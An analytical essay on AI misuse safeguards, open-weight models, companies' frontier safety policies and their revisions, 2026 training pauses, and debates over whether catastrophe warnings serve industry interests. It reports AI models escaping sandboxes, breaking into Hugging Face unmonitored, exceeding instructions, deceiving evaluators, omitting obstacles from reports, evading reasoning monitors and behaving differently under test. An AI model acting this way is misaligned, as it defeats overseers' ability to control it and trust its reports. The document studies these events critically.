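Open-weight models complicate the safety case, which compares an assistant with safeguards to no assistant at all. An attacker who tires of the safeguards can download an open-weight model instead. Suppose such a model adds 0.4 percentage points per month in the invented example. Novices would use it, and expected successes would be 1.08 a year. The safeguards on the closed model would then prevent only 0.27 successes a year, not 0.90. The gap between a closed model and the best open one therefore limits how much the closed model's safeguards can achieve.

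### What a few months buy

That lead is temporary for any particular ability, so its value depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes it as preparation time. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to fix flaws in Firefox. Anyone who later downloads an equally good open model cannot use those flaws against people who have updated their browsers, so the lead has permanently prevented some attacks.

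But a fix protects people only once it reaches them, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If defenders use the delay to find more flaws but take just as long to deliver the fixes, they may give attackers more fixes to turn into attacks.

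Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Both may be right, but about different defenders. A browser maker can protect millions of people with one update, while a hospital with old equipment may be no safer after six months.

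A delay has some value even if nobody makes use of it, because attackers who rely on open models are always working with older abilities. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, open models that lagged by four to seven months could complete tasks only about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models could. But attackers would eventually reach each level, so the delay would only postpone the harm.

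In biology, a few months is too short to build most defences from scratch. Rescorla expects protection to come largely from measures in the physical world, such as controls on materials and screening of DNA orders. A delay helps most where governments have already started work on these measures.

GovAI's model allows a rough estimate of how many lives delay alone might save. In its scenario, AI's help to lone attackers adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that completely blocked that help for four months would save about 4,000 lives in expectation, if GovAI's very uncertain figures were right.

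## Do companies' safety policies bind them?

Safeguards on closed models delay misuse only while developers keep them in place. Developers may be tempted to remove them because they use computing power, turn away honest customers and may hold up a release while competitors go ahead. In September 2023, Anthropic tried to guard against this temptation by publishing rules for itself in advance, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frontier safety policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that GovAI published in early 2026.

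Critics call these policies theater because the companies write the rules, interpret them and can change them. One test of this charge is whether a policy has ever made a company give up something it wanted and would not otherwise have given up. Passing this test does not prove that the policy makes anyone safer, since a company can spend a lot on a useless safeguard. But if following a policy never requires a sacrifice, the policy probably just describes what the company was going to do anyway.

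### From test to decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development.

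OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

At OpenAI, staff test the model, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections it needs, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. So at both companies, the people who decide whether a model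 is safe enough usually include those who run the business.

Loose wording gives companies more freedom. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained in April 2025 that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He also noted that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI was still working out much of that response in August 2026, when it had a model that might have such abilities.

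Anthropic's policy has a different gap. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped all references to hacking, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview that April because of its hacking ability, no hacking threshold in its policy required it to. The company gave up two months of sales of its best model. This is good evidence that it will sometimes forgo revenue out of caution, but it doesn't show that the policy binds it.

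### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained a much stronger commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

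Anthropic's promise was always weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the 2023 version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said so. But he concedes that people could easily have thought the company was committing itself irrevocably.

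His defence works better against the accusation of bad faith than against the accusation of theater. If the public took comfort from a promise that Anthropic could drop when it became inconvenient, the promise reassured people more than it protected them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

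Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer dropping the promise openly to either way of keeping it. Anthropic could have paused, which it believed would leave less careful companies in the lead. Or it could have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

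This is a good argument for candour, but it is also an admission that the rule would probably have failed when it mattered. Williams and Freund write that they worried less than others about losing the pause commitment partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

### What remains of it

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, which depend on its rivals.

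| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no rival will soon catch up | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals at the same level have strong protections | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| Some rivals at that level have weak protections | No promise to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing |

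Anthropic is therefore least bound when racing a careless competitor, which is when it would be most tempted to cut corners. These promises also apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model could give novices substantial help with a biological weapon long before it reached that level.

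For biological and chemical misuse, Anthropic more modestly promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, whatever others do. These protections include classifiers, restricted access and payments to people who report weaknesses. Removing the classifiers would save money and please some customers, so Anthropic gives something up for as long as it keeps this promise. Williams and Freund stress that the 2026 rewrite did not weaken any existing protection.

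OpenAI can also loosen its policy in response to a careless rival, provided the overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If several developers have such clauses, one careless company can allow all the others to loosen their policies.

Developers can also change the thresholds in their policies. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the threat model.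 Anthropic keeps a public log of such changes, and some of them added oversight, so frequent revision doesn't prove evasion, but a threshold doesn't firmly bind a company that can change it two weeks before a major release.

### Grading the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined whether AI companies had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. More than two years later, what the companies had done to fulfil them remained "highly uncertain based on public information". The researchers proposed that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

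Companies can also point to rising scores on tests that carry a safety label. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether such scores measure anything besides general ability. Their title is their term for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on a common scale. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's general ability was its score on that combination:

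*capabilities score of model i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

Here *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Finally, the researchers measured how closely the models' ranking by general ability matched their ranking on a safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they counted anything under 40% as low.

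| Test of "alignment" with human preferences | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore rise in these supposed safety rankings just by training a bigger model.

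The result is less damning than the word "safetywashing" suggests. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two rankings have in common, which is 62% for MT-Bench but only 39% for Chatbot Arena. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations, which might be much lower among leading models of similar ability. More importantly, both tests measure which answers people like, while safety policies depend on tests of dangerous ability, which are supposed to track ability. Ren and colleagues give good reason to distrust a company that advertises scores on tests like MT-Bench as progress on safety. For misuse, mistaking capability for safety could be serious, because a more capable model may also be more useful to an attacker. But these results are little help in judging whether a capability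 threshold works.

### The pauses of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, there were few public examples of companies giving something up for safety. In July, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical hacking capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

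Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements.

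These measures were a real burden on OpenAI, but the policy may not have caused all of them. OpenAI named both the break-in and the Critical threshold as reasons, and the order of events partly shows which led to which measure. The first restrictions came before the Astra assessment, so the break-in must have prompted those. OpenAI explicitly linked two later measures to the assessment: the strictest security for Astra work, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Either the break-in or the assessment could have prompted the two-week training pause.

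The framework probably affected how OpenAI treated Astra. But it left the company to decide what counted as adequate protection, and OpenAI decided that weeks after a public failure. Without the break-in, it might have settled for much weaker protection. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the whole framework.

The break-in also raised the possibility that OpenAI had already broken its own rules. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that on a plain reading of the framework, the models involved were already Critical, because they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. If so, the framework required strong protections during development. Yet OpenAI admitted that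 the escaped model was never monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions, but later wrote that it had rated its earlier models High. One successful attack does not show that a model can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", though it might meet the second definition if Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target. A company that writes a rule this open to interpretation can usually find a reading under which it complied.

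In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. An incident, not a threshold, prompted this second pause, as it had the first. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. If the company's account is accurate, the pause improved its security and was not just for show.

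Monitoring appears to have improved as well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence, because engineers can easily build a detector that catches an incident they have already studied.

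Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused higher-risk training for several weeks. Its policy had no threshold for hacking, so these steps too look like a response to events.

### The cancelled release

The decision that looks most expensive was OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the cancellation to tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

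The cancelled release suggests that OpenAI does not treat safety testing purely as a performance. But it is weak evidence about protection against misuse, because the tests concerned how the model behaved on its own. Deception is also not among the three kinds of ability that the Preparedness Framework tracks, although it could undermine the protections that a Critical model needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company needed more time to meet "our safety standards", but does not link the decision to a particular threshold.

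The delay was short. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking and High for biology, and it was the company's first released model rated High for self-improvement.

OpenAI's own tests of the successor had mixed results. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the successor behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant to attempts to get around their safeguards, and partly fixed this by adjusting their refusals. The comparisons thezvi quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model, so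 they don't show how far OpenAI corrected the faults that had stopped the October release.

The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. A company can therefore follow its policy exactly, publish every score and still reach a conclusion the scores do not support.

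Some employees think that even these measures are insufficient. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was outrunning human control. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some feared that executives would put commercial interests first. It also reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The employees are anonymous, and neither company has announced a general halt. But people who can see the unreleased models apparently do not trust the policies to restrain the executives who apply them.

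### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Independent reviewers could make it harder for a company to get around its own safety policy. Anthropic's rules for them are fairly strong on paper. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and together they see the whole risk report except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

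However, Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report covers a model past its very high threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, which may be private. A dangerous model that falls short of the research threshold might never get one. The reviewers have about 30 days to comment after the chief executive has approved the report, so they can embarrass the company but cannot stop it. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

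Anthropic's employees are another check, since they can report violations anonymously and at least 200 of them receive the full report. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a lightly redacted one.

At OpenAI, outside testers often report through the company. Evaluations by AISI and the research group Apollo Research, for example, appear as sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But METR and Redwood Research published their own findings in October after a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The reviewers therefore had enough access to find serious faults and were able to publish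 them. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, so the public still has to take the company's word for it.

### Promises and legal duties

Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 leaves that decision to the companies. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

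Laws have begun to make some of the companies' promises mandatory. Williams and Freund point out that safety policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has passed a law on audits. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A fine that large would give an executive a reason not to skip a safeguard, if the company expects regulators to notice.

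The legal duties do not cover everything in the voluntary policies. Anthropic's policy states that where legal requirements differ from its own rules, the company will meet them through separate documents. OpenAI has also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on assessing systemic risks. This separation lets a company set more ambitious goals than it would risk putting in a document that a regulator could enforce, but it also lets the company abandon those goals without breaking any law. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated in September 2026 that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

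## Who gains from warnings of catastrophe?

The companies that write these safety policies also issue some of the loudest warnings about AI, and critics commonly suggest three ways they benefit. The first is advertising, because a product said to be capable of killing millions also seems powerful enough to be useful to businesses. The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. On this account, the leading developers frighten governments into adopting rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. The third is that talk of future catastrophe distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing.

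Critics often run these answers together, but they predict different things.

| Story | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The people selling AI warn more than anyone else | Equal concern among people with nothing to sell |
| Shutting out rivals | Companies lobby for rules that cost their rivals more | Companies back rules aimed at the largest developers |
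| Distraction | Concern about present harms falls when catastrophe is in the news | Concern about both holds up or rises |

The stories can also contradict each other. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, written by an assistant professor at IIT Bombay for The Indian Express, argues that the industry wants governments to believe in AI's immense power and then "stay out of the way" while it regulates itself. A company that wants no rules cannot also be planning to use rules against its rivals. Different companies may have different motives, but then a critic has to show which company has which motive.

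### Danger as advertising

The term criti-hype comes from a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were academics and journalists who accept a company's boast that its product will transform everything, but say the change will be for the worse. In 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that critical researchers prefer to study hyped technologies that few people use yet, and neglect the ones already doing harm.

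As Vinsel uses the term, a warning can be criti-hype even if the person giving it has nothing to sell. The 2023 chatbot studies that lacked a search-engine control might qualify. The charge that companies spread criti-hype about their own products came later and extends the term by adding a claim about who profits.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe help the AI industry justify investment. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, and to Evan Hubinger, who still works there and put the chance of that above 10% in the next decade. Seymour does not doubt that both men believe what they say, but he writes that "the risk is the justification." If superintelligent AI is coming and could be fatal, the reasoning goes, conscientious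 companies must build it before reckless ones do, so the danger becomes a reason to invest rather than stop.

The Indian Express article describes the financial motive for hype. It puts investment in data centres and language models at a trillion dollars over six years, while revenue is still in the hundreds of billions and goes mostly to chipmakers. Such an industry needs investors to expect much more growth. But this motive explains optimistic hype at least as well as warnings, since a promise to cure cancer would also attract investors and would not alarm legislators.

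### Rules that shut out rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. A month later, a senator expressed alarm at Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 hackers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Both men had interests at stake, since Sacks invested in technology companies and Meta had released some of the best-known open-weight models.

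LeCun's fear about open models has some basis. The government-commissioned report that Emily Bender attacked in 2024 recommended that officials "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for offenders. It also called for requiring companies to get government permission before training models above a certain size. Such rules would remove competitors who give away something close to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. However, the report came from two brothers who had won a government contract, not from an AI company, and OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from such rules even if they never asked for them.

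California's SB-53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, doesn't fit the regulatory capture story well. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic more than a start-up. A defender of that story could reply that a rich company can handle the paperwork more easily than a rival that has just passed the revenue threshold. But that is true of most regulation, and by that reasoning almost any support for a safety law would look like capture.

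In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a subtler accusation, that the companies gain authority rather than market share. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, and their main concern is military AI. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later devised methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure risks and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

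Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and safety organisations have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable, as well as assessing the risk. They call this "safety revisionism", in which terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" still sound reassuring but have lost the strict meaning that engineers gave them. Their complaint fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which set their own capability thresholds. It would hold even if every warning were true, because a real danger does not justify letting the company creating it decide how much of it the public should bear.

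### The distraction argument

Bender thinks that people who fear AI and people who promote it are "locked in their own conversation with each other". Both talk about the technology, which takes attention away from the people who build, sell and use it. Her example is the same government-commissioned report, which proposes punishing people for publishing a model's weights but, in her view, would do nothing about the harms AI companies already cause.

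Philip Ball developed the argument in Prospect in autumn 2026. He objected that the press treats industry insiders as the natural authorities on AI's dangers and labels everyone else a sceptic. He also quoted Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warned that "we lose sight of where the real power lies" if governments build rules around a fantasy about the future.

Ball and Seymour attack predictions of extinction, but neither dismisses misuse. Ball lists it among AI's "very real" risks, including help with biological weapons, though he thinks that could be hard to achieve. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's article, reports that he counts fraud, blackmail, sabotage and attacks on infrastructure among the concrete dangers that talk of superintelligence obscures. In both critics' view, the predictions draw some attention away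 from misuse. Bender, by contrast, doubts that chatbots add much to the danger of misuse.

Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people more willing to accept its mistakes. Warnings that exaggerate what a model can do could have these effects as easily as advertisements.

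In three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from other concerns. Headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract the public from immediate harms. It does not cover legislators, who have limited time and may feel that one AI law is enough.

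People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe can still be critical of the companies building it. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026), published in the same magazine two weeks before Marcetic's article, argues that AI poses existential risks and that managing them will require taking on the industry's concentrated power.

### Are outsiders as worried as insiders?

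The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three stories "clearly false". He helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI catastrophe, so he is not a detached observer. He gives three reasons: experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be stupid.

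For the first, Alexander points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Both began warning publicly about AI in 2023. The third, LeCun, says he is not worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander also lists people who quit AI companies to raise the alarm. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024.

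*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 10–25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Bengio, 10–20% from Hinton and less than 0.01% from LeCun. Several people who don't sell AI give estimates above 80%. If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, we would expect Amodei's estimate to be near the top of the list, and it is not. But the figures are second-hand, and the people on the list did not all mean the same thing by catastrophe.

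Insiders and outsiders are also harder to tell apart than Alexander suggests. Hinton worked for Google until he resigned. Alexander counts Paul Christiano among those who left, since he quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies him as a current member of OpenAI's board. He is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, one of the groups that examine AI companies from outside.

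Giving up a fortune is strong evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, because people have made sacrifices for many mistaken beliefs. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) suggests that sincere error can come from culture rather than profit, since Western societies have produced a long series of popular predictions that technology would end civilisation, from nuclear war to overpopulation. The essay adds that each prediction still has to be judged on its own reasoning.

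### What 1,580 researchers were asked

Alexander's broadest evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest round was in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people invited by mistake.

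For the main question, respondents estimated how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. This question had no deadline, but another version specified the next hundred years.

Across all versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so Alexander is correct, but only just, that over half did so. The median was exactly 10%, so no more than half gave a higher figure. The essayist Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, which he takes to mean that the field has reached no consensus. The 50 Nordic researchers and experts in a smaller poll, described in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*,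 were just as divided. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought the evidence for it very weak.

The obvious objection is that the response rate was low, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. The 51% amounts to about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event was asked nearly the same question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

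AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers a good defence, based on the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid respondents, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Most importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore did not produce that result. Academics and people in industry both had medians of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's comparison but does not show that they were equally concerned.

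The survey is decent evidence that worry about extinction extends well beyond the companies, which the advertising explanation does not predict. But it is poor evidence of worry about misuse, because the question does not specify a cause. A respondent who fears that AI will escape human control and one who fears that a terrorist will use a chatbot could give the same answer.

The same survey contains a more relevant result that Alexander does not mention. Respondents rated how much concern various developments deserved over the next thirty years. About 70% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The spread of false information came first, at 83%, so these researchers had not been distracted from nearer harms. But AI researchers have no special knowledge of virology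 or terrorism, and their concern does not measure how much a chatbot helps anyone.

### Old beliefs and bad plots

Alexander's second reason rests mainly on Amodei's history. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated the risks of superintelligence with the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in an exchange that fills 62 pages. By 2017 he was at OpenAI, and he told a podcast he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. In this account, at least, Brockman was the executive who cared most about money, and he saw no commercial use for the safety plan.

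This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. Seymour could accept all of this, though, because he also says the fears predate the companies and were part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Sincere beliefs can still spread because they are profitable. Investors choose which founders to back, so founders whose convictions happen to attract money end up running large companies. The old conversations were also about superintelligence, so they aren't evidence that Amodei worried about amateurs misusing chatbots before his company had one to sell.

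The last of the three reasons is that such plots "would be incredibly dumb". Events in September 2026 give this some support. After Coxon resigned and Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, many lawmakers called for regulation, while President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". If the warnings were meant to capture the regulator, they alarmed one part of the government and antagonised another. Some companies had also paused work, to their own detriment. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and Seymour's version doesn't require a strategy. It requires only that the warnings help the industry, and nobody has measured whether they do.

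### Money on both sides

Each side accuses the other of being paid for its views. Much of the money for warnings comes from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has long been among the largest funders of both AI safety and biosecurity research. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, later led Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite. A foundation can influence a field without buying conclusions. If it funds people who already take a danger seriously, they will produce most of the research on it, and a researcher who finds nothing to worry about may struggle to justify continuing the work.

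AI Impacts says it has no incentive to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. That is a reasonable answer about one survey, but it also confirms that the field is well funded.

On the other side, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a campaign against people who warn about AI. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling AI safety a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left". All nine surged immediately after Coxon's resignation. He traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House and the AI industry, including the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy.

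Johnston runs the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, so he is a party to the dispute. He searched for accounts that were pushing these arguments, so his findings cannot show what share of all sceptics have industry ties. One would also expect a simultaneous surge after any big news story, whether or not anybody coordinated it. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known links to the industry, and that safety groups are well funded too. Still, his evidence shows that parts of the AI industry are spending money to discredit the warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings serve the industry as a whole.

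### How much a motive should count

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the company issuing it profits from alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If a company with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the outsider's estimate to 69%. If a company that profits from alarm would also warn 90% of the time when the danger was real, but 60% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the estimate only to 27%.

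The second warning is much weaker evidence of danger, but it is still evidence. It would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear than when there was a real danger. Sceptics who treat a warning as false because it is profitable are mistakenly counting it as evidence of safety.

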